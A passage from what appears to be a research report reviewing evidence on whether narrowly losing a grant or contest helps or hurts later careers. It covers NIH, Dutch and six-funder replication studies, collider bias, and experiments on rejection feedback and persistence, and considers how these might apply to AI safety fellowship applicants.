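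By this method, a near miss raised the chance that a paper would become a hit by 6.1 percentage points (p = 0.041) and added 9.67 citations to the average paper (p = 0.046). Both estimates are larger than the simple differences, but imprecise. Given the p-value, the true effect on hit papers could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 12 points. Wang and colleagues got consistent results with wider score bands and several other definitions of a junior scientist and a hit paper, so the findings are less likely to be a fluke of one particular choice. But most of these checks reuse the same people, so they can't replace a second study.

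### Whether the weaker near misses simply left

If rejection drives out the weaker near misses, those who remain will look stronger as a group even if none of them has improved. Wang and colleagues call this the screening hypothesis, and they tested it by selecting the narrow winners just as strictly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 out of 100 narrow wins stay active and only 68 out of 100 near misses do. Wang and colleagues' test would remove 12 of the remaining narrow wins, so that both groups shrink by the same amount. The 12 would be those who most lower the group's results, having gone on to write the most papers with the fewest hits. The near misses who left were probably weaker than average, but they are unlikely to have been exactly the weakest. The test therefore raises the narrow wins' results more than the loss of weaker applicants would have raised the near misses' results,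 which is why Wang and colleagues call it conservative.

The near misses stayed ahead on hit rate and citations per paper, and the regression discontinuity estimates for both measures remained significant. The difference in hit papers per person was still not significant. The applicants' earlier records also suggest that screening was modest. Near misses who left had weaker records than those who stayed, but the same was true of narrow wins. Before the decision, the near misses and narrow wins who stayed had looked alike on all ten measures.

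This is fairly good evidence that weaker people leaving can't explain the whole gap, but it depends on the assumption that rejection only pushes people out. If rejection also made some stubborn people stay who would otherwise have left, the remaining near misses would include a type of person that the narrow wins lacked, and removing the least successful narrow wins wouldn't correct for that.

The test also doesn't show that failure made anyone better. The narrow winners might have got worse, for instance if a five-year grant tied them to a project they would otherwise have dropped. To check this, Wang and colleagues added a third group, clear winners who scored 10 to 20 points better than the line. Before the decision, the clear winners averaged 2.3 recent hit papers each, compared with 1.7 for the near misses. Ten years later, after a similar removal step, the two groups performed about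 equally well. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the near misses had improved. But the clear winners had grants too, so if a grant makes people slightly less likely to write highly cited papers, it would have affected them as well.

If the near misses did improve, the reason is unknown. Wang and colleagues tested whether they had taken on more novel research, found better-known collaborators, changed direction or moved to another institution. These factors didn't explain the gap, individually or together. They also found weak evidence that near misses moved towards fashionable topics, but accounting for this didn't shrink the near misses' lead. They suggest that greater effort, which can't be seen in grant records, may be part of the explanation.

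### Who comes out ahead

Early winners later did better in the Dutch study, while in the American study the near misses who stayed in the NIH system did better. Much of this conflict arises because the studies counted different people. The Dutch figures include everyone who applied for a Veni, whether or not they ever tried for another grant. The American citation figures leave out people who had disappeared from the NIH system, and near misses were more likely to disappear.

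Suppose again, using the invented figures from the removal test, that 80% of narrow wins and 68% of near misses stay active. Suppose also that each remaining near miss produces 19% more hit papers than each remaining narrow win, and that those who leave produce none. For every 100 people who started out in each group, the near misses would then produce only about 1% more hit papers than the narrow wins. Some of those who left probably kept publishing, so the last assumption is too harsh, but the example shows that losing people can roughly cancel out a real gain among those who stay. A study of the whole group might then find no difference in citations at the cutoff, as Bol and colleagues did in the Netherlands.

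The two studies also measured different kinds of success. Grants and professorships are awarded by committees, which may reward someone for having won before, while citations come from other researchers, most of whom don't know who narrowly missed a grant ten years earlier. An applicant who narrowly lost could easily write better papers than one who narrowly won and still have a harder time getting grants or a professorship.

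The findings on funding are the hardest to reconcile. In the Netherlands, the gap between narrow winners and near misses kept growing for eight years. In the United States, near misses received on average $0.29 million less from NIH than narrow winners over the first five years, and then the difference disappeared. That gap is much smaller than the $1.3 million an R01 pays, so many of the near misses who stayed had presumably won another NIH grant within a few years. Rejection was closer to a delay for them, so the US study is weaker evidence about people who never win funding.

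*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011), an older study of NIH grants, falls between the two. It also compared applicants around the funding line. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, winning had a small but significant effect on later NIH funding and little effect on the number of publications. The effect on funding was apparently weaker than in the Netherlands. A rejection may do more harm where there is less money to turn to. Wang and colleagues also cite Ganguli's study of grants to scientists just after the Soviet Union collapsed, which found that a grant made people more productive and less likely to leave.

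The main Dutch and American results each come from a single funder. Researchers have since repeated the tests elsewhere, and RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that early winners pulled ahead across several funders and countries. The early-career setback effect is harder to confirm because near misses choose whether to come back, and any test has to account for that choice.

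## The replication across six funders, and who chooses to reapply

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), a partnership of research funders and universities, tested both the Dutch and the American findings on one set of records. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) analysed 109,624 applications to 14 programs at six funders, three in Canada and one each in Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom.

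They posted the study as a working paper in June 2025, with a second version in August. The journal eLife then published it as a reviewed preprint, with the reviewers' comments publicly available alongside the paper. The eLife version is the first one, from before any revision. It calls narrowly funded applicants "near-miss" and narrowly rejected applicants "near-hit", the reverse of the usual meanings. In this report, near misses are still the applicants who narrowly lost.

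### How large the Matthew effect is

Among all applicants, 26% of those who won an early-career grant later won a grant from the same funder again, compared with 15% of those who were rejected. Much of that gap reflects differences in ability. Among the 1,699 applicants closest to the funding line, 20% of narrow winners and 18% of near misses won a later grant. Traag and colleagues put the difference at about three percentage points, using unrounded figures.

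The reported probability for this comparison, 0.087, is the posterior probability that near misses were really more likely than narrow winners to win later funding, given the data and the model. The odds are therefore about ten to one that narrow winners did better. The figure looks like a p-value, but a p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if winning made no difference. If the two groups are about equal in size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from one percentage point in the near misses' favour to six in the winners' favour.

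Even six points would be well below the 16 that Bol and colleagues found in the Netherlands. The Dutch funder they studied, NWO, isn't one of the six, and its competition may matter more than most. Bol and colleagues describe the scheme as the main source of funding for young Dutch scientists, so people who miss out have few other places to apply.

Results varied more between funders than RoRI's announcement implied. At Luxembourg's national research fund (FNR), 46% of narrow winners and 14% of near misses later won funding. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), near misses did better, at 50% against 38%. At the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), narrow winners did slightly better than near misses, but among all applicants the unfunded did better than the funded, at 23% against 16%. Most of the differences between narrow winners and near misses at single funders were small enough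 to be due to chance.

Traag and colleagues suggest that CIHR's results may partly reflect its bridge grants, which support highly ranked applicants who missed out. They also think FNR's gap may be large partly because it encourages follow-up applications. There is little evidence for either explanation yet, but since results vary between funders, the average of two or three points may not apply to a particular program.

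### Why winners get more later grants

Comparing only applicants near the funding line leaves out most applicants. To include the rest, Traag and colleagues built a statistical model in which each applicant has a hidden "quality", inferred from citations and review scores. The model then estimates how winning a grant affects what happens next among applicants of the same quality.

For an applicant of average quality, the chance of having applied again within five years was 36% after winning and 29% after losing. The model assumes that people reapply at a steady rate:

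chance of having applied again by year t = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

The two percentages correspond to rates of about 0.089 and 0.069 a year, so at any given time a winner was about 30% more likely than a loser to submit a new application. This difference is large enough to account for the whole gap near the line. If near misses win later grants 18% of the time, and winners differ only in being 24% more likely to have applied within five years (36 divided by 29), winners would win later grants about 22% of the time. This is only a rough check, because the application rates come from the model of all applicants and the 18% comes from the narrow band.

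Earlier winners didn't get better review scores when they reapplied. The model's estimate was slightly negative, at −0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1, though its sign depended on the funder and the assumptions. FNR found no advantage in its own 1,263 applications from 511 people, and takes this to suggest that its reviewers don't systematically prefer people it has funded before.

In the Netherlands, Bol and colleagues had concluded that committees do evaluate past winners more positively. Both conclusions may be right about the funders they cover. *Early-career setback and future career impact* points out that an earlier grant is one of the merit criteria in later Dutch competitions, so a Dutch committee that gave credit for one would only be following its instructions.

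The finding on review scores has the same weakness as the Dutch comparison of Vidi applicants, because reviewers score only the people who apply again. If the weaker near misses don't reapply, those who do should be better on average than the returning winners and get higher scores. Equal scores could then mean that reviewers gave past winners extra credit. The quality variable is meant to correct for this, but it works only as well as citations and earlier scores measure quality. The evidence that winners apply more often is stronger, because it held under all the assumptions that Traag and colleagues tried at every funder tested separately except Health Research BC, in the Canadian province of British Columbia.

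### Where the setback effect appears

To test for the early-career setback effect, Traag and colleagues looked at people near the funding line who applied again five years later, and the papers they had published in between. They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so a score of 2 means twice the average. The near misses' papers scored 6.35 on average and the narrow winners' papers 3.90. This appears to repeat the American result with a much larger gap.

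The gap disappeared when Traag and colleagues counted everyone near the line, including people who never came back. It also disappeared, at every funder, when they followed reapplicants for ten years instead of five. Wang and colleagues had found that the American near misses were still ahead in years six to ten. Traag and colleagues mention their ten-year result only in a sentence on methods, and one reviewer asked to see the full analysis. Fewer people can be followed for that long, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

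In the public reviews of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, another reviewer argued that the setback effect seems to come from only one of the six funders, FWF. The detailed results mostly support this. The near misses' lead was statistically significant only at FWF. Near misses were also ahead at CIHR and FNR, by margins that could be due to chance, and behind at the other two Canadian funders. At the sixth funder, the Wellcome Trust, nobody near the funding line had reapplied, so no comparison was possible. With so few people per funder, a non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect, but if rejection generally improved people, the effect should have appeared at more than one funder.

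The reviewer who asked for the ten-year results also raised an explanation that doesn't involve rejection. Many early-career awards require a new line of research, so winners may spend a few years on work that other scientists haven't noticed yet. Near misses who continue their established work would then lead at first but not later, which would fit a gap that exists at five years and not at ten.

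A British study that also followed rejected applicants whether or not they reapplied found no sign that rejection helped. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) covers 814 people who reached the final stage of the Medical Research Council's early-career competitions between 2006 and 2016. The winners later brought in more research income, but they didn't have significantly more publications or citations than the people who lost. Among women, the winners' papers were better cited than the losers'.

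The British comparison is less strict than a comparison at a funding cutoff. Stavropoulou and Viney weighted the two groups to match on measured characteristics such as age, earlier funding and publications, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. They also left out 45 rejected applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder. These were probably among the strongest rejected applicants, so leaving them out makes rejection look somewhat worse.

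### How collider bias could produce the effect

Traag and colleagues think the setback effect is probably collider bias, a false association created by studying only people who passed a filter. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn in *Collider scope* that this bias can arise both from how people enter a study and from how they drop out. Here the filter is reapplying, which depends on both whether a person was rejected and how well their research is going. Among those who reapply, rejection and good research can therefore be correlated even if neither causes the other.

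Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses. In each group, half are strong researchers whose papers average 40 citations and half are ordinary researchers whose papers average 20. Everyone writes the same number of papers, and rejection doesn't change anyone's work, so both groups average 30 citations per paper.

Suppose that 90% of the winners apply again, whether strong or ordinary. Suppose also that 90% of the strong near misses apply again but only 50% of the ordinary ones do, perhaps because ordinary researchers have less to show after a rejection. The returning winners are 45 strong and 45 ordinary researchers, who average 30 citations. The returning near misses are 45 strong and 25 ordinary researchers, who average 32.9. Someone who saw only the researchers who returned would find that the near misses wrote better papers, even though rejection had not improved anyone's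 work.

In this example, Wang and colleagues' removal test, which took out the least successful narrow winners, eliminates the false gap. It removes 20 ordinary winners, leaving 45 strong and 25 ordinary people on each side.

The test stops working if strong near misses are more likely to return than strong winners. That could easily happen, because someone with several years of funding has less need to apply again soon than an equally good researcher with none. Suppose that 70% of all winners return, along with 90% of strong near misses and 30% of ordinary ones. The table gives both examples:

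| | Strong people who return | Ordinary people who return | Average citations | Average after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example: narrow wins | 45 | 45 | 30.0 | 32.9 |
| First example: near misses | 45 | 25 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Second example: narrow wins | 35 | 35 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| Second example: near misses | 45 | 15 | 35.0 | 35.0 |

In the second example, 70 winners and 60 near misses return, so the test removes ten ordinary winners. The near misses are still ahead by 3.3 citations, and all of that lead is false. The test can't correct it because removing ordinary winners doesn't bring back the strong winners who chose not to reapply.

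The second example breaks a condition that the economist David Lee had already set out in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008). Lee studied whether Job Corps, an American training program for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. A lottery decided which applicants entered the program, but only people with jobs have wages, and the program affected who had a job. Lee removed workers from the group with the higher employment rate until the rates matched. Removing the lowest-paid workers gave one limit for the effect, and removing the highest-paid gave the other. The method assumes that the program moves people in only one direction, either into work or out of it. If it helps some people into work and leads others to leave work for further study, the two trimmed groups may contain different kinds of people.

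For grants, the equivalent assumption is that rejection may stop some people from reapplying but never leads anyone to reapply who wouldn't have done so after winning.

Traag and colleagues simulated a more extreme case in which grants had no effect on anyone's citations. A fifth of the winners reapplied, regardless of how their work had gone, while only the most cited tenth of the losers did. Removing the less cited half of the returning winners makes the groups equal in size, but it compares winners from the upper half with losers from the top tenth, so the losers are still cited more.

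### Whether this explains the American result

A simulation shows that collider bias could produce the effect, but doesn't establish that it did. If the near misses who reapplied were already better researchers, their earlier papers should have been better too. Among people near the line who reapplied, the near misses' earlier papers scored higher than the narrow winners' (4.79 against 4.24), but that difference could be chance. The American data showed no such difference before the decision.

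That similarity is reasonable evidence against the idea that rejection selected for fixed ability, but weaker evidence against selection on what happened afterwards. Two people with the same record can have different luck over the next five years. Perhaps a near miss whose papers do badly gives up on grants, while a winner whose papers do badly applies again anyway. The returning near misses would then have better papers from that period than the returning winners, even though their earlier records were similar.

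This could happen under Wang and colleagues' main definition of an active scientist, which counts only people who applied for or held an NIH grant after the period in which the study measured their papers. People could therefore see how their work had gone before deciding whether to stay. The regression discontinuity estimates for citations cover only active scientists, so they have the same weakness.

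Their best reply is a further check that counted everyone who published at least one paper in the period, whether or not they dealt with NIH again. The near misses still had a higher hit rate and more citations per paper. Publishing one paper is a much easier filter to pass than applying for a major grant, so there is less room for collider bias, though the check still leaves out people who stopped publishing altogether.

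Using similarly loose filters, Wang and colleagues found a gap and Traag and colleagues found none. The studies cover different countries and periods, and they don't measure quite the same thing. Wang and colleagues could look for individual hit papers, while the six funders shared only totals and averages for each applicant, to protect privacy. Something about NIH may have led its near misses to do better work. But the claim that a narrow rejection generally improves the people who persist now has little support outside the original study, and a program shouldn't count on it.

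### Weak points in the replication

Most of the 14 programs have no exact cutoff, because panels discuss the scores and sometimes depart from them. Traag and colleagues therefore had to estimate each funding line, then compared the five funded and five unfunded applicants closest to it. If a panel chose between two similar applicants for a reason that also affects later success, such as a persuasive supporter on the panel, the comparison would attribute an effect to the grant that it didn't have. The two groups looked nearly identical in age, year of PhD, earlier publications and earlier citations, which makes a large distortion less likely.

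The study also tracks each applicant only within a single funder, so a near miss who moved abroad or won a grant elsewhere counts as someone who never reapplied. This probably exaggerates how many near misses stop applying, and therefore the size of the Matthew effect. A reviewer asked why the team hadn't linked applicants across all six funders. Privacy is a likely reason, since FNR, at least, anonymised its records before sharing them.

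Reviewers also questioned the quality variable. The model assumes a skewed distribution in which a few researchers are far better than everyone else, and one reviewer doubted that real applicants are like that. Another noted that the model omits the rise of new scientific fields and changes in what funders want to support. These objections matter less for the participation effect, which hardly depended on the model's assumptions. But the estimated effect of winning on later citations changed from positive to negative when the model assumed that citations track quality more closely, so that estimate is little use as evidence either way.

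### Whether the findings carry over to fellowships

Nobody has repeated these comparisons with applicants to AI safety fellowships. Fellowships differ from grants in several ways that affect how far the grant findings apply to these applicants.

One difference is career stage. Grant applicants usually have a PhD, a publication record and a university job. A fellowship applicant may be a student or a software engineer who has never worked in the field. They can leave by carrying on with what they were doing, so a rejection may be more likely to end their involvement. But they have also invested less, and some may not have been very committed to begin with.

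The awards also differ in size. An R01 or a Veni can pay for the research that supports the next application, while a first fellowship covers only two or three months. A fellow gains mainly from the mentor, the contacts and the line on their CV, so money is less likely to drive a Matthew effect among fellows, and reputation might matter more. The finding that grant reviewers don't favour past winners is little reassurance, because an employer skimming hundreds of CVs may give a well-known fellowship far more weight than a panel scoring full research proposals would give a past grant.

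Timing also matters. In the replication's main test of the setback effect, people came back after five years, usually for a different grant for more senior researchers. A fellowship applicant may be able to reapply to the same fellowship within months. That leaves less time to lose interest, and one rejection does less damage when the next round is close. Some near misses will also have become fellows within a year, which would shrink any lasting gap between the two groups.

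The number of other routes open to rejected applicants probably makes the most difference. Near misses in the Netherlands had few. In the British study, 45 of the 451 people rejected at the final stage (10%) won an early-career award elsewhere. AI safety has several fellowships, as well as jobs and independent grants, so a near miss at one program may well turn up at another, and staff at the first would know only that the person never reapplied. But the extra routes help less if every program rejects the same people for the same reasons.

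Reapplication also means something different for grants and fellowships. The grant studies could compare how often winners and near misses applied for the next grant, because both groups were eligible. People who complete a fellowship generally have no reason to apply for the same one again. The closest equivalent to the participation effect would be a difference in how often fellows and near misses later apply for research jobs, PhD places or grants in AI safety. A program would have to track both groups well beyond its own application records to measure this.

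If I had to forecast from the grant evidence, I would guess that narrow rejection makes some capable fellowship applicants less likely to apply for the next opportunity. Nobody can yet estimate the size of this effect.

Collider bias applies to AI safety more readily than any of the findings do, because it doesn't depend on the size of the award or the age of the applicants. Suppose a fellowship finds that its returning applicants do better than first-time ones. Rejection may have spurred them on, or they may have used the extra months well. Or the weaker applicants may have given up while the stronger ones came back unchanged. To tell these explanations apart, the program would need returning applicants' scores from both rounds, and the first-round scores of rejected applicants who didn't reapply.

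## Why rejected people stop, and what feedback does: studies from other competitions

The grant records show that many near misses never applied again, but not why. Some may have been discouraged and no longer wanted to apply, even though their chances were as good as before. Others may have wanted to apply but no longer had the money, the time or the job that an application requires. Others may have learned from the rejection that their chances were worse than they had thought, in which case it can be sensible to stop.

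A program should respond differently to each of these. Encouragement might bring back someone who was discouraged, but it doesn't help someone who stopped because they needed income. An applicant who has correctly concluded that they are unlikely to get in is better off without an email urging them to reapply. A near miss who is told only that they were unsuccessful may wrongly conclude that they were far from getting a place, and accurate feedback would correct that.

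Economists have partly separated these reasons by studying contests where trying again takes almost no effort or money, or where the researchers control what the losers know.

### Losing a contest in the laboratory

*Do women give up competing more easily?* (Buser and Yuan, 2019) combines laboratory experiments with records from the Dutch Mathematical Olympiad. In the main experiment, detailed in the working-paper version (Buser and Yuan, 2016), 188 participants in Amsterdam had three minutes in each of six rounds to add up sets of five two-digit numbers. Before each round, they chose either to earn 25 cents per correct answer or to compete against a random opponent, earning 50 cents per correct answer if they won and nothing if they lost.

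Of the 92 people who competed in the first round, those who won mostly kept competing. Men who lost competed in an average of 2.6 of the next five rounds, and women who lost in 1.1. Opponents were random, so of two people with the same score, one could win and the other lose by luck. By comparing such people, Buser and Yuan estimated that losing made men 24 percentage points less likely to enter later contests, and women 59 points less likely. The drop was about as large among women who were good enough to win more often than not, so they gave up money by staying out.

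Losing might have lowered women's confidence in their ability more than men's. To check, Buser and Yuan paid participants for accurately predicting their own rank before each round. Accounting for these predictions didn't shrink the difference between men and women. When a lottery decided the outcome, women were also no more likely than men to give up a risky option after losing. But the lottery result is imprecise because only 62 people chose the risky option at the start. It is compatible with an extra drop among women of up to about 32 points, nearly as large as the 35-point difference in the contest.

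Buser and Yuan conclude that losing to another person in itself made women less willing to compete. Lack of money can't explain the result, since anyone could enter the next round for free.

### Narrowly missing the next round of a mathematics contest

The first round of the Olympiad is a two-hour test that pupils take at their own school, and roughly the top 1,000 go on to the second round. Pupils in their fourth year of secondary school can enter again the next year whatever their score. Buser and Yuan had records for all 10,004 fourth-year pupils on the pre-university track who took part from 2010 to 2014, and used a regression discontinuity to compare those just above and just below the cutoff for the second round.

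Missing the second round made girls about ten percentage points less likely to enter again but had almost no effect on boys. With wider bands of scores, the difference between boys and girls was six or seven points. The separate estimates for each sex are less certain. In a later version of the paper, the effects were about one point for boys and 11 for girls, each with a standard error of about six points, so the effect on girls could plausibly be anything from zero to more than 20 points.

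In *Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement*, Ellison and Swanson (2018) repeated the test with about 100 times as much data, from American high school contests held between 1999 and 2007. Boys who just missed the score for a prestigious second exam were three percentage points more likely not to take part the next year, and girls were five points more likely, with standard errors below one point. A narrow miss therefore discouraged boys too, and the extra effect on girls was much smaller than in the Netherlands.

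About a third of the American students just above the cutoff didn't return either, so most of the near misses who stopped would have stopped even if they had made it. The return rate of near misses alone wouldn't show this.

Students are unlikely to have responded differently because they learned something accurate about their ability. Those on either side of the line had nearly the same score, so anyone who knew their score had nearly the same evidence. Someone who heard only that they hadn't qualified could reasonably have taken that as stronger evidence of low ability. The comparison also can't separate the disappointment of missing out from the encouragement of getting through, because students above the line had a second exam to look forward to.

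### Taking the information out of a loss

*Does Unfairness Hurt Women?* (Piasenti, Valente and colleagues, 2023) more directly separates discouragement from learning. In this online experiment, 2,086 people in Britain and the United States counted zeros in tables of digits for 90 seconds, each competing against a random opponent. They then learned whether they had won and chose whether to compete again.

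Piasenti and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment, all with a fair second contest. In the fair version, the better performer always won the first contest. In the unfair version, the worse performer won it a quarter of the time, and participants knew this but not whether it had happened to them. The third version was equally unfair, but participants also learned their true rank and whether they had outscored their opponent. They could then learn nothing more about their ability from the official result, so any remaining effect of losing had to come from something else.

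The table shows how much losing, compared with winning, reduced the chance of competing again among people who had performed equally well:

| First contest | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 43 points | 36 points |
| Unfair | 20 points | 36 points |
| Unfair, but participants learned their true rank | 3 points | 17 points |

Men seem to have treated losing almost entirely as information about their ability. They reacted less when losing was a weaker sign of ability, and hardly at all when it was no sign of it. Women also reacted much less once they knew their rank, but losing still had an effect of 17 points, which looks like discouragement. The difference between men and women in the last version was significant only at the 10% level, so it could still be chance.

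Among the men who lost, 19% competed again after a fair contest and 36% after an unfair one. Among the women, 16% and 22% did, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that some rejected people would be less discouraged by a result if they knew how much luck went into it, and MATS says that luck plays a part in its own selection. But the participants had lost only 90 seconds' work, and the typical payment for the whole study was about £2. Missing out on a year of paid research is likely to hurt more, even for applicants who know that luck was involved.

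### Whether women really are more easily put off

Studies of real applications mostly agree with Buser and Yuan. *Leaning Out* (Brands and Fernandez-Mateo, 2017) found that women were less likely than men to consider another job with an employer that had rejected them. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo studied more than 10,000 executives competing for top jobs in Britain, according to Next Avenue's *What Keeps Women Out of Upper Management?*. They argue that because few women hold senior roles, a rejection makes women doubt whether they belong at that level.

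How the employer behaved may also affect whether rejected candidates reapply. London Business School's *How to stop women leaning out* quotes one unsuccessful candidate: "Life's too short to repeat unpleasant experiences." But an executive who turns down a second approach from the same firm may still be applying to its competitors, so avoiding one employer doesn't necessarily mean giving up on a career.

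In *Beyond rejection*, Pereda, Montoya Diaz and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern at the largest economics conference in Brazil, where rejected women were less likely than rejected men to submit a paper the next year. Younger women and those in lower-quality departments accounted for the difference, and they may also have the least time and money to write another paper.

In other studies, the gender difference disappeared or reversed. Piasenti and colleagues found none after a fair contest. *What Titled Tuesdays Teach Us About Gender and Competition*, a study of online chess tournaments, found none in how players returned after losses, and suggests that regular feedback is the reason. In *She Couldn't Agree More*, a laboratory experiment, men and women were equally persistent after a loss with no explanation, and differed only when they were told that the cause was bad luck, too little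 effort or too little ability. Beck-Werz and Fritz (2025), in *Are women more resilient?*, found that men avoided competing after implicit negative feedback, while women competed again regardless of the previous result.

Women seem more likely than men to give up after losing in several real-world settings, but the evidence doesn't show that they always are. The most precise estimate of the difference at a cutoff is only about two percentage points, and the laboratory results depend heavily on what the losers hear about why they lost.

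### Founders who learned their rank

The best evidence on detailed negative feedback comes from competitions for new companies. In *Learning from Feedback*, Howell (2021) studied competitions in which founders present business plans to judges. An earlier version of the paper covers 4,328 ventures in 87 American competitions. In 34 of these, a company that ran the scoring software emailed founders their rank after the round. In the other 53, founders learned only whether they had won or lost. Howell had the ranks from all 87 competitions, including those where founders never saw them.

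Low-ranked ventures would be more likely to close even if nobody told the founders their rank. Howell therefore compared the gap between low-ranked and high-ranked losers in the two kinds of competition. A venture counted as continuing if it had at least one employee besides the founder in August 2016:

effect of telling = gap where founders knew their rank − gap where they didn't

Losers in the bottom half were 6.2 percentage points less likely to continue than those in the top half when founders didn't know their rank, and 14.8 points less likely when they did. The 8.6-point difference is about 13% of the overall closure rate of 66%. Most of the effect appeared within six months.

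Howell describes this as the effect of negative feedback, but part of it may come from good news. The published coefficients imply that low-ranked losers were only about two percentage points less likely to continue if they knew their rank, while high-ranked losers were nearly seven points more likely to. The competitions that gave feedback also attracted more mature ventures, which survive more often anyway, so these figures don't cleanly separate the two effects. Howell does think feedback persuaded near-winners to carry on at least as much as it persuaded the weakest to stop. If so, telling people their rank can help keep near misses as well as prompting weaker applicants to stop.

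Howell didn't assign the feedback at random, but founders couldn't have chosen a competition for its feedback, because none of the competitions advertised it. The Cleantech Open competition gave founders their ranks only in 2011. A low rank reduced survival by 11 to 13 points more that year than in the surrounding years, which makes it less likely that differences between competitions produced the main result.

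The founders' behaviour looks more like learning than discouragement. The ranks were informative, since founders ranked a tenth of the field higher were 1.8 percentage points more likely to raise outside money later. Founders also reacted much more when there were more judges, which fits with learning because an average of many opinions is more reliable. Some may also have been hurt. Lack of money is a poor explanation, because everyone in the comparison had lost and feedback didn't affect whether they later raised money.

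### Whether it was good that the weaker ventures stopped

Telling low-ranked founders their ranks was probably beneficial, though Howell couldn't measure the overall costs and benefits. The ranks predicted later success, and a founder who stops after six months is free to do something else. Howell estimates that if the 1,603 low-ranked losers who didn't get their ranks had received them, another 137 ventures would have closed, on top of the 1,186 that closed anyway.

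The main danger is that a few of those 137 would have become very successful. Among low-ranked ventures, other companies later bought 2.1% of those that knew their rank and 3.2% of those that didn't. All of these purchases seemed to be small, and no low-ranked venture in either group went public. Founders who quit after bad news were no less likely to hold a leadership job later, judging by their latest job title. Howell had no data on earnings, so some could have ended up with less money.

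A research field could lose more than this if it values rare breakthroughs and its reviewers are bad at spotting them. A low score is useful to its recipient only if it predicts what they would go on to do. Among third-stage MATS applicants, the composite score only modestly separates ranked from unranked people. An applicant near the cutoff who is told that they came 300th could therefore stop for a poor reason. It would be accurate and encouraging to tell them that they reached the final stage.

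Feedback can also encourage capable people to compete when they had initially chosen not to. In another of Buser and Yuan's experiments, with 184 new participants, people who took the fixed rate still learned whether they would have beaten their opponent. Of those who started with the fixed rate despite having better than even odds of winning, 74% were competing by the fourth round, compared with 30% in the main experiment, where they got no such feedback. The change was mostly among men, and women who would have won were slower to start competing.

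### Trials of what to say in a rejection

Only a few trials have varied what rejected applicants hear and then measured whether they reapplied. *Closing the Gender Gap in Re-Applications for Senior Roles* (Bohnet, Chai and colleagues) studied 1,386 people an organisation had rejected in the final round for a senior role. They are close to near misses, since all had passed the earlier stages. One randomly chosen group received information meant to boost their confidence. In another, women also heard that the organisation was committed to increasing gender diversity. Both messages closed the gender gap in reapplying.

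That is encouraging, but a gap can close because more women return or because fewer men do. Bohnet and colleagues report that the two messages worked in different ways. A program that wants more near misses to reapply should check the return rates of women and men as well as the gap.

*Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence* (Bapna, Benson and Funk, 2021) tested how the reason given for a rejection affects later applications. A staffing agency in India randomly sent 8,653 unsuccessful candidates one of three text messages, which gave poor "fit", "quality" or no reason for the rejection. Women were less likely than men to apply for later jobs, but this gap almost disappeared when the message mentioned fit or gave no reason.

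The agency assigned the reasons at random, so they contained no real information about the candidate. Any effect of the wording therefore didn't come from candidates learning something true about themselves, even if they thought they had. The result also shows that more explanation isn't always better. But a program that told everyone they were a poor fit would mislead those who needed to improve, and they might reapply with the same weaknesses.

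Yang, a researcher at the Wharton School, has suggested adding the number of applicants to rejection letters, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025). The idea is untested, but it would take very little effort and would show applicants how common rejection is.

*Staying in the game* (Cairo, 2025) describes an ongoing trial that should provide more evidence about researchers. The trial randomly varies the information that rejected grant applicants receive from the Lundbeck Foundation, a Danish research funder. It will record both whether they intend to reapply and whether they do. It began in March 2025 and runs until the end of 2028.

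### What separates people who improve from people who don't

Getting people to reapply helps only if they then have a reasonable chance of success. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied why some people who fail repeatedly eventually succeed. Their largest dataset contains all 776,721 R01 grant applications from 1985 to 2015, submitted by 139,091 scientists. They ran the same tests on startup founders and on terrorist organisations, whose attacks counted as successes if they killed someone.

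Yin and colleagues found that people's attempts improved on average, but that long runs of failure were more common than luck alone would produce. This fits neither of the two simple theories they began with. If success were pure luck, later attempts would be no better than earlier ones. If everyone learned from failure, attempts would improve and long runs of failure would be rare.

Their own model treats an attempt as a set of separate components. For a grant proposal, these might be the budget, the preliminary data and the plan for managing data. Each component has a score from 0 to 1. Before trying again, the applicant either reuses the best version from the last k attempts or writes a new one, which gets a random score. The better the old version, the less likely they are to replace it:

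chance of writing a new version = (1 − best score)^α

A larger α means people are more willing to leave good work alone. If α is 0.6 and the best version of a component scores 0.9, the applicant rewrites it about 25% of the time, and nine times out of ten the new version is worse.

Whether the applicant keeps a good version depends on k, the number of past attempts they draw on. With k = 1, they look back only at the latest attempt, so a single worse rewrite permanently replaces the good version. The chance of this on the next attempt is about 23%. With k = 2, they can return to the good version after one worse rewrite and lose it only if they write two in a row, which has about a 5% chance of happening over the next two attempts.

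In Yin and colleagues' model, this small difference leads to either stagnation or progression over many attempts. Below a threshold of k = 1/α, people keep losing good components, and their attempts soon stop improving. Above it, they keep what works, so their attempts get better and take less time to prepare. With α at 0.6, the threshold is about 1.7, so someone who draws on one past attempt stagnates and someone who draws on two progresses. Drawing on three gives the same long-run rate of improvement as drawing on all past attempts.

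The model therefore predicts that people who eventually succeed will try again faster and faster, while the others won't. This was true in all three datasets, and the two groups already differed by the second gap between failures. If one eventual winner and one person who never won are drawn at random from the NIH applicants, the timing of their first three failures is enough to tell which is which about 70% of the time. Before they stopped, the people who never won had failed about as many times in a row as the eventual winners, and their first attempts had scored about as well.

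This is evidence against judging persistence by the number of attempts alone. The idea that reusing good work makes the difference is less certain, because Yin and colleagues observed scores and dates, not which parts of a proposal people kept. The improvement from first to second attempt among eventual NIH winners was only weakly significant (p = 0.093), though comparisons with later attempts also showed improvement.

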